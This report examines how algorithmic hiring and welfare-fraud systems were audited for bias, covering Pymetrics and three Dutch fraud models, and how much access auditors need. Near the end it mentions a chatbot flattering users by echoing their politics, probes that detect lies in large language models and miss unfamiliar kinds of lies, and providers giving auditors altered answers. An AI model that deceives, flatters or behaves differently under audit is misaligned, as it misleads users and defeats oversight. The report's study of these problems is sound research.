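| Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
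| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Additional recommendations if the group had matched the most recommended group in those positions | 11,513 | 29,320 |

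The figures of 26 and 15 per cent are shares of the applications submitted by Black and Asian applicants, respectively. Some summaries, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly give them as shares of the applicants.

The gaps in the flagged positions were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to them, so 11,513 additional recommendations would have raised their recommendation rate by 29 percentage points. The equivalent increase for Asian applicants is 25 points. Adverse impact on Black applicants also varied by occupation, occurring in 16.7 per cent of computing and mathematics positions with enough data and 3.1 per cent of those in sales.

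Few positions had adverse impact by sex, with 17 disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men. When the researchers combined race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do, 43.84 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men the figure was 35.43 per cent. Both are well above the 25.87 per cent for Black applicants as a whole, but part of the increase arises because the measure compares each group with the most recommended one, and dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest recommendation rate.

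### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 90% | 70% | 0.78 for White applicants |
| Second job | 30% | 50% | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| **Both jobs pooled** | **60%** | **60%** | **1.00** |

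Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the vendor's figures are equal when the two jobs are combined. Favoring Black applicants for the first job does not help a Black applicant who was rejected for the second.

The two biases cancel out in this example, but that is probably not the main reason Pymetrics passed when the researchers pooled its data, because only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants. Pooling can also hide a large disparity when most positions have small gaps or none. If a quarter of Black applications faced a 29-point gap and the rest faced none, the overall gap would be about 7 points. With a rate of 58.3 per cent for White applicants, the impact ratio would be about 0.88, which passes.

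Pooling results across jobs can even reverse a disparity if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor recommends 80 per cent of White applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40 per cent of White applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants for finance jobs. The impact ratio is 0.75 for both types of job. But if 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs and the rest for finance, while 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply for finance jobs and the rest for warehouse jobs, the pooled rates are 54 per cent for Black applicants and 48 per cent for White applicants.

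Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling data is at best an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which were written with a single employer's jobs in mind. They note that Pymetrics researchers had published pooled results that showed no cause for concern, and that official guidance for New York City's hiring audits may also lead auditors to pool data. But Pymetrics's manual, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, called for a separate test of each position and location.

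The 2020 code audit examined a check that the vendor ran on each model separately. It did not measure applicants' outcomes. The web page that Bommasani and colleagues made for their study wrongly lists the audit as earlier work that missed the disparities by pooling the vendor's data.

### Why models that passed the check might fail in use

Both studies could be right, because the audit found that the company tested its models properly on the reference group, while the later study found that the models' recommendations were unequal among real applicants for some jobs.

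In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana says that the study has no causal evidence. She guesses that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone living near the poverty line may have good reason to avoid risks in the balloon game. She adds that the models learned from clients' existing employees, who were probably not very diverse. These guesses could explain why a model would favour some groups, but not why the company's check missed it, because a proxy that works among real applicants could also show up in the reference group.

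One possible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the reference group. Suppose a model recommends only cautious players, and half the Black and half the White members of the reference group are cautious. The impact ratio is 1, so the model passes. If 60 per cent of White applicants for a job are cautious but only 45 per cent of Black applicants are, the ratio among applicants is 0.75. Balanced numbers in the reference group ensure that there are enough people from each demographic group to measure its selection rate, but those people may still play differently from members of the same demographic group who apply for a job in finance.

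The company also used some models for more than one position. The study's data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 models screened applicants for more than one employer. A model could therefore pass one check before release and then treat groups equally in one position but not in another.

The models may also have differed from those the auditors saw. The audit covered the company's standard process in the summer of 2020, but the applications span four years. Some clients asked for changes to the process, and one of the seven completed notebooks contained heavy modifications. The auditors also had no data from four games the company had recently introduced to test numerical and logical reasoning. In the later study, some applicants played 12 games and others played 16, but the paper does not report whether disparities were larger with the extra games.

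Different cut-offs may also explain some of the difference. The company checked its models at two percentiles. Bommasani and colleagues followed the company's advice and counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, but some clients divided applicants into three or five bands. As in the Texas teaching applications, the disparity may depend on the cut-off, so an employer that interviewed only "highly recommended" applicants could have had a larger or smaller disparity than the study reports.

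Chance probably explains some of the flagged positions but not most. Before correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent, and on Asian applicants in 75, or 8.5 per cent. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests and aims to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of the positive results, or about four of the 82 positions that remained for Black applicants. However, the tests are for any difference between two rates, not for a true impact ratio below 0.8. A position whose ratio would settle at 0.83 with more applicants could therefore have fallen below the threshold by chance.

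Finally, the company may have found some of these disparities itself. If a model failed a retest after a year and the company replaced it, the applications from that year would still be in the data. The paper does not report any retest results.

An investigator with the models, the original reference groups and the applications could test several of these explanations by running each flagged model on its reference group again. If the model passed there but failed among real applicants at the same cut-off, the cause would probably be a difference between the applicants and the reference group. If it failed on the reference group too, either the company had not applied its check properly or the model had changed since the check. Neither the code nor the log of recommendations is enough for this comparison.

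### When most applicants' race is unknown

Only about 40 per cent of applicants in the later study stated their race. In 2020 Pymetrics told the auditors that more than 75 per cent of players completed its survey. Employers could decide whether Pymetrics asked these questions, which may explain some of the difference.

The missing answers also left many positions untested. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They did not try to guess anyone's race, partly because they did not have applicants' names.

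Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total harm, because some affected applicants did not state their race and some positions with adverse impact had too little data. This is a good argument about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, because employers that collect information on race may differ from those that do not. An employer worried about discrimination might be more willing to collect this information and also more careful in choosing a model, in which case the untested positions would be worse than the tested ones.

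### Rejected by every employer

The data also let the researchers follow applicants across employers, which an audit of a single employer cannot do. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average rate in the data, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected by all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected every time.

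An applicant could take the games only once every 330 days, so the company reused the results for several applications. The researchers argue that relying on one vendor therefore leads to repeated rejection. For comparison, they analysed the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which invented applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as would be expected if the employers had decided independently.

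That comparison is less convincing because the field experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weaker applicants would be rejected more often even if every employer used a different vendor. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection.

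They also asked Pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with its other models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, though some would have had to apply widely to find an employer whose model recommended them. The experiment required the vendor's help in running the models, but no access to the weights.

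### No evidence on job performance

The data agreement allowed Pymetrics to start fixing any problems before the researchers published negative findings, and to have those efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes no such efforts. Another company acquired Pymetrics in August 2022, and the data end that December, so the study cannot show how its current models treat applicants.

Neither study shows whether the games identify good workers. Wilson and colleagues said this question was outside their expertise as computer scientists. Pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation on the validity of its games, and they urged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well anyone performed after being hired.

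Adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The study applies a US standard to applicants from many countries, and the most common city in its data is London. Even for a US job, one would need evidence of how well the games predict performance in that job to decide whether the test was justified or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

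## Public-benefit models opened to outsiders

Pymetrics could negotiate who examined its models and on what terms. Public bodies have less control, because journalists can use freedom-of-information laws and parliaments can demand answers. Outsiders have examined how three Dutch systems were built. All three were designed to choose whom to investigate for wrongly claiming public money. Rotterdam and Amsterdam built models for welfare, and DUO, the national education agency, used a points system for student grants. Being flagged for investigation is the unfavourable outcome in all three, so a group flagged at a high rate is worse off.

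### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to have broken the benefit rules. Each year, staff investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Some investigations covered only documents, but in others officials searched people's homes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayments.

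Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED. Lighthouse journalists had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city also handed over the list of inputs, the model's performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists.

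Rotterdam withheld the file containing the trained model, without which nobody could calculate a score. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts the year-long dispute that followed. The city argued that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that most of the inputs were traits people can hardly change, such as age. An independent committee heard their appeal in September 2022, and days later the city agreed to release the file.

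Rotterdam released the training data by accident. The city had refused to disclose them on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead, but the file behind the charts also contained the individual records, without names or postcodes.

### What the files showed before anyone ran the model

The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, the length of a person's last relationship and whether the person played sports. Some were caseworkers' opinions, for instance about a person's appearance. An inspector could object to many of these inputs from the list alone. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

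Only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, so the model's treatment of young people was based on very few cases. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of those the city checked at random. The label for rule-breaking covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud.

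The difference arose partly because many of the records came from tip-offs and from campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tip-offs uncover more violations than campaigns do, and women's records are more likely than men's to come from tip-offs, the model will learn to associate women with violations even if men break the rules just as often.

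The code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, so an inspector who took it as a safeguard would have been mistaken.

Reading the model itself was less helpful. It was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each of its 500 trees used the answers to up to nine questions about a person, and each was trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The effect of one answer could therefore depend on many others.

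### What running Rotterdam's model added

The journalists ran two kinds of test, treating the highest-scoring 10 per cent as flagged. They first compared the scores of the real people in the training data. They then ran a paired test on the whole population by changing one trait for everyone. For instance, they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared them.

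| Comparison | Real people in the data | Same people with the trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' rate of flags, compared with the overall rate | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Rate for people who had not met the Dutch language requirement, compared with those who had | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |

Parenthood itself explained only a small part of why the model flagged so many parents. Much of the rest came from traits common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, other differences between women and men partly hid the effect of sex, so changing sex alone produced a larger gap than comparing real women with real men. Overall, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. In an artificial dataset that imitated the real one, it flagged men slightly more often, even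 though being a woman still raised a person's score. The list of inputs showed that the model used sex, but not which sex this disadvantaged.

Language had a larger effect. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. But it flagged both Turkish and Dutch speakers less often than average, which an inspector who saw language on the list would probably not have guessed. Changing only age raised the average score from 0.45 for the oldest people to 0.56 for the youngest.

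The journalists also tested combinations of traits and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. They chose these profiles partly because earlier tests had shown which traits raised the score, so the figure describes an extreme contrast rather than the typical gap between migrants and other residents.

Even with this much access, the journalists could not calculate error rates, because the leaked records did not say who had broken the rules. They could show that the model flagged more women, but not whether it wrongly flagged more women. They also had no representative sample of recipients, though the artificial data mostly gave similar results. The city retrained the model every year, so the findings apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

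Rotterdam accepted the findings and said it had found similar bias in its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and later concluded that the Dutch language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

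In 2019, Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, hoping to avoid such problems. The model would take over from caseworkers the job of screening new welfare applications and sending suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find something wrong in a higher proportion of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

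The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They kept 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input contributes to the score. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, and they approved the project.

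An inspector would have found little to object to in the model's inputs, but its training data, drawn from about 3,400 past investigations, had problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective, so the model could learn any biases in them.

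The journalists asked for the code and documents in early 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned totals for each group. These totals gave the journalists error rates, which they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall findings.

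### A bias that changed direction

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because unjustified investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, another measure showed the other group at a disadvantage. Among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch and 33 per cent of the non-Dutch.

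To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, which means counting some records more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants of Western nationality, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 of non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The developers could count each Western applicant who deserved investigation as 1.25 people and each of the others as 0.83, and do the reverse for non-Western applicants. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 people who deserved investigation and 50 who did not. Nationality would no longer predict the outcome, so a model trained on the data would be less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality.

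The table shows whom the city's caseworkers and each version of the model were more likely to flag wrongly.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | No correction attempted |
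| Live pilot, summer 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, the first model flagged full-time parents more often than others. Reweighting unintentionally widened that gap, even before the pilot. The city had not checked for differences between parents and other applicants, so only the journalists' analysis revealed the gap.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the people it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those the caseworkers flagged. The extra flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low, because the model had learned from data in which problems were far more common than among real applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that might not have explained or reversed the new bias.

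Nobody has established why the direction changed. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, as in the earlier example of one lending rule used in two towns. Investigators may also have judged the live cases differently. Chance could also have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 11 per cent of 800 women and 9 per cent of 800 men, a relative difference of 22 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 times in 100.

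### Whether Amsterdam should have tried

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the city's pilot, said the team could not rule out that the model discriminated. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said a model with such a large bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

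Some critics had opposed the project regardless of what the tests showed. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave a bias against groups such as migrant women. He also raised a question that bias tests cannot settle, which was whether a government should use past cases to predict its citizens' behaviour.

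Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. That is a fair objection to calling the cancellation a victory for equal treatment. But the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems during the pilot, so the city had little reason to keep it. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its human decisions but has postponed it several times.

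### DUO's three-factor risk profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to sort students into risk categories, which helped staff choose whose address to check. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the profile added up points for the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more out of 180 meant high risk.

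Anyone at DUO could understand these rules, which did not include migration background. The distance rule might even seem sensible, since a student registered near their parents' home could easily still live there. The profile scored more than 350,000 students before journalists drew attention to it in June 2023. They had asked lawyers about court cases in which DUO accused students of misusing the grant. In 367 of 376 cases the student had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). But only 32 of the 70 lawyers replied, and the cases covered only students who had gone to court. The figure could not show whether the disparity came from the profile, from the staff or from differences in who appealed.

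DUO stopped using the profile that month and commissioned investigations. It had no records of students' origins, so Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* relied on data from the national statistics office. DUO sent the office students' citizen numbers with their education, age, distance, risk category and the result of any check. The office matched these to its population records and returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten. The auditors could then compare the share of students with a migration background among everyone with a grant, those the profile rated high-risk and those staff chose to check.

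Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, found that the profile was biased against students with a non-European migration background because of the points it gave for vocational education and for living near one's parents. Manual selection by staff then increased the bias, which reading the profile could not have revealed. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO had known since 2010 that its staff mainly picked vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames for home visits. DUO found more misuse among students with a non-European background, but Algorithm Audit attributes this mainly to DUO checking them more often.

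Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. They used software to group students from 2014 by only the three factors and the profile's results, to find groups with very different rates of high-risk ratings. They then used the national statistics to estimate the origins of the students in each group.

| Typical students in the group | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
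|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

If students in the same group were equally likely to be rated high-risk whatever their background, these figures would mean that the profile gave that rating to about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background and 18 per cent of the others. The real gap may be different, because backgrounds and ratings also vary within each group. The software identified the students the profile singled out, but only the national statistics showed that they were disproportionately from migrant families.

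The same statistics showed that students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background, but the profile gave more points to younger students. An inspector who assumed that all three factors worked against students with a migration background would therefore have been wrong about age.

### Apology, repayment and a possible new model

The education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In May, after seeing the national statistics, the minister told parliament that the bias seemed more pronounced than previously thought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The Dutch data protection authority separately found that DUO had broken privacy law because it had no objective justification for the risk factors, DataGuidance reports.

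In November 2024 the government decided to reverse all the fines and repayment demands that about 10,000 people had received because of these checks. DUO started repaying them in September 2025. In April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) accepted that the state was also liable for damages. It planned to offer these people €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment if they preferred. About 12,000 others, whom inspectors had visited but not penalised, would be offered €500. The scheme will cost an estimated €80 million, about half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. It will also compensate some students who misused the grant, because the government treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained.

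DUO has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023. But the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report from June, states that DUO is also working towards a new risk-based selection model that is effective and does not discriminate. DUO lacks enough clean data on past checks to validate such a model. The old records are a poor substitute because they reflect whom DUO chose to visit. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination wants the government to give up such profiling and check either people at random or everyone. The minister has promised an independent review of any new system before DUO uses it.

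### Comparing the three systems

How easy a system was to understand had little to do with how soon anyone discovered its bias. DUO's profile used only three factors, yet it remained in use for over ten years. Rotterdam's model was by far the hardest to understand, but its list of inputs alone gave obvious grounds for objection. Amsterdam chose its model's inputs carefully, but the city still found bias when it tested the results.

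The auditors also needed something different in each case. In Rotterdam, the journalists needed the model file, which let them change one trait at a time and separate the effect of being a parent from the effects of traits that go with it. They could not have done this with a log of past scores. The training data made their tests more robust, and in the code they found a bias check that nobody had run. In Amsterdam, the crucial evidence came from investigators' examinations of flagged applications, and a test on old cases would have missed the reversal in the pilot. For DUO, the auditors had the complete rule but could not measure its effect by migration background until a third party supplied the population data.

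An audit of the profile alone would have missed part of the discrimination at DUO, because staff discriminated further when they chose whom to visit. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and so learned that the two were biased against different groups.

These three fraud-detection systems come from one country, and outsiders could study them only because of unusual circumstances. Rotterdam gave outsiders access after a long dispute, Amsterdam was willing to share its work, and DUO was already facing a public scandal. These cases cannot show how common such bias is elsewhere. Agencies that refuse access might have more to hide, or might be worried about privacy and trade secrets. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that US agencies often turn down requests for information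 about similar systems, so in many places outsiders do not even know which inputs the models use.

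## How much access an auditor needs, and what happens when answers are altered

The people who examined the Dutch systems worked with whatever access they could get. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor should ask for. Casper and colleagues argue, for five reasons, that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejects all five in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She agrees that three of them are true but denies that they matter.

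### Five objections and the replies

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so Casper and colleagues say that an auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. O'Neil replies that her audits use all the historical data she can obtain, which show how the system treated real people, rather than invented inputs. That works well for a credit model that has run for years, but a new model has no such data. The records also come from the provider, so the audits O'Neil defends need more than the ability to submit queries, and part of the disagreement is about what "black-box" means.

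Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately, such as a chatbot's model and a filter that blocks some of its answers. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out where. Her example is the health model that understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer's team established that harm using scores and health records, without the model's weights, but had to train new models to confirm the cause.

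Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its reasoning is still biased, and that developers who know the tests can adjust the model to pass them. O'Neil does not mind what the reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes, and would use several tests instead of one. But a system that passes at first may later fail. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model looked fair by nationality on old cases but not in live use. A commenter on O'Neil's post says that every system needs constant monitoring because things change.

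The two sides agree that black-box methods for explaining decisions are unreliable. O'Neil goes further and calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". But Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may still have a right to an explanation, and a table of approval rates would not provide one.

Output tests give little guidance on how to repair a model. Developers can retrain it on the cases it got wrong, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. O'Neil considers repairs a job for engineers. An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to report only problems that could be fixed. This division of labour makes sense when the provider wants to improve its model. It helps less in a disparate impact lawsuit, where the person suing may have to identify a less discriminatory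 alternative and has no engineers to ask.

Casper and colleagues also argue, on a point O'Neil's post does not address, that output tests can find failures but cannot rule them out, while an internal examination might provide evidence that a failure will not happen. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. The same reasoning could apply to race, but language models often do represent race internally. So far internal access has been more useful for finding bias than for ruling it out. In one case, steering vectors revealed a preference that a simple output test had missed.

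Providers worry that deeper access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk:

- An interface can run the auditor's analyses on the provider's computers without letting anyone copy the weights.
- Auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the finished tests run on the real ones.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.
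- Contracts can impose the kind of confidentiality rules that financial auditors already follow.

If the provider runs the tests itself, though, the auditor has to trust the results, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They regard black-box access as the minimum, because only a test of the finished model shows how that model behaves. They propose deciding what else an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor has to choose what evidence to collect, how to turn it into a verdict, how often the verdict may be wrong, and what to assume about the data, for example that the people tested resemble real applicants.

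The auditor also has to choose what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose the law allows a bank's approval rates for two groups to differ by up to five percentage points. The auditor tests the bank's model on 400 people from each group, and it approves 70 per cent of Group A and 62 per cent of Group B. The measured gap is eight points, but with samples of this size it could easily be three points too high or too low by chance. If the auditor presumes that the bank complies, the bank passes, because a true gap of five points could well produce these figures. It fails if the auditor presumes a violation, because the figures do not show that the true gap is within the limit.

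A bank that is presumed compliant has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since small samples seldom prove a violation. If a violation is presumed instead, the bank has a reason to hand over more, because it must prove that its gap is small enough. Even a bank with a measured gap of two percentage points would need data on nearly 1,400 people per group to show, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that its true gap is below five points.

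Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor testing a claim of disparate impact needs much more than black-box access and knowledge of who applies, because the claim concerns results. They accept that such a test cannot show what the developers intended, whether the developers followed good practice, or how they should correct the model. It also does not necessarily reveal whether the model treated a particular applicant unreasonably.

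In an earlier version of their paper, Cen and Alur respond to Casper and colleagues. They agree that broader access allows deeper audits, but ask how much auditors can achieve without it, because companies and the law often restrict access. They suggest that auditors also get limited access to training data or procedures where they need it, and that requirements could vary with company size.

### Measuring the value of access, queries and computing power

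In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained 1,650 small neural networks to classify invented people, each described by five numbers, including one for group membership. During training, they rewarded some networks for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of demographic parity gaps.

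Another neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor and estimated the gap from a model's answers to between 4 and 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's decisions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each decision, then the activity of the model's three hidden layers, one at a time from the output inwards. The researchers measured computing power by the probe's size, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the models and tested them on 253 others.

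For a second task, they trained 1,500 similar models. This time the probe received one query and the provider's reported answer, and had to predict whether that answer was genuine. The detection score is the chance that the probe rates a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| What the auditor gets more of | Reduction in the error of the estimated gap | Effect on detecting altered answers |
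|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.04 to 0.10, with a probe of at least 10,000 numbers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Access to the model's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |

An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points, so larger query sets made a substantial difference to the estimated gap. With 100 queries and a large probe, the decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate, and seeing inside the model added little. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

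A probe that saw only the model's decisions detected altered answers no better than chance, however many queries or however much computing power it had. The model's raw score added 0.08 to the detection score on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. But a detection score of 0.69 is still far from reliable. The experiment gave the probe no outside information about the model's real answers. An auditor who can compare the reported answers with those that ordinary users receive has a better chance of detecting changes, even without seeing inside the model.

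The exact figures may not apply to real audits, because the paper used synthetic applicants and models with only five inputs, far fewer than real credit models have. Auditors also seldom have more than a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. Without them, an auditor would have to count approvals, and a count based on 50 people per group could easily be off by several percentage points. The paper's charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they typically were. Other auditing methods might do better with the same resources.

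The paper's third task used probes to detect lies in large language models with up to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer helped a lot, and further layers added little. However, even with full access and the most data, the probes' average detection score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. The task did not involve discrimination, but it suggests that a detector of altered answers might also fail when a provider does something the detector was not trained to recognise.

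### When the auditor and the public get different answers

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the system the public uses. A provider that knows it is dealing with an auditor may answer differently, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the problems still to be solved. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had cleaned up the results Japanese regulators would see when they searched its advertisement library for scams.

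Testing more cases helps, but does not solve the problem. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how far a deployed model could differ from an audited one while still agreeing with it on every case the auditor checked. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and changing any of 900 particular decisions would widen the gap between the groups. Even if the auditor checks 300 of those 900, the other 600 could in the worst case add 60 percentage points to the gap. The calculation assumes the company can build any model it likes. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the worst case. It grew by less still when the auditor checked more people, but it did not disappear.

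### Comparing two sources of data

An auditor can compare the answers a provider gives to regulators with the answers ordinary users get. In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study platforms that offer regulators a special interface for requesting data. Their example is a video platform whose interface reports each creator's popularity and earnings. The public website shows the number of views and the rate of pay for each video, so an auditor can calculate each creator's totals and check every figure the interface reports.

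The researchers simulated 1,000 creators, a third of whom earned ten times as much per view as the rest. They measured how often the less popular of two creators also earned less. This happened 77.6 per cent of the time, below the 80 per cent they required. The website data gave the same result as an honest interface.

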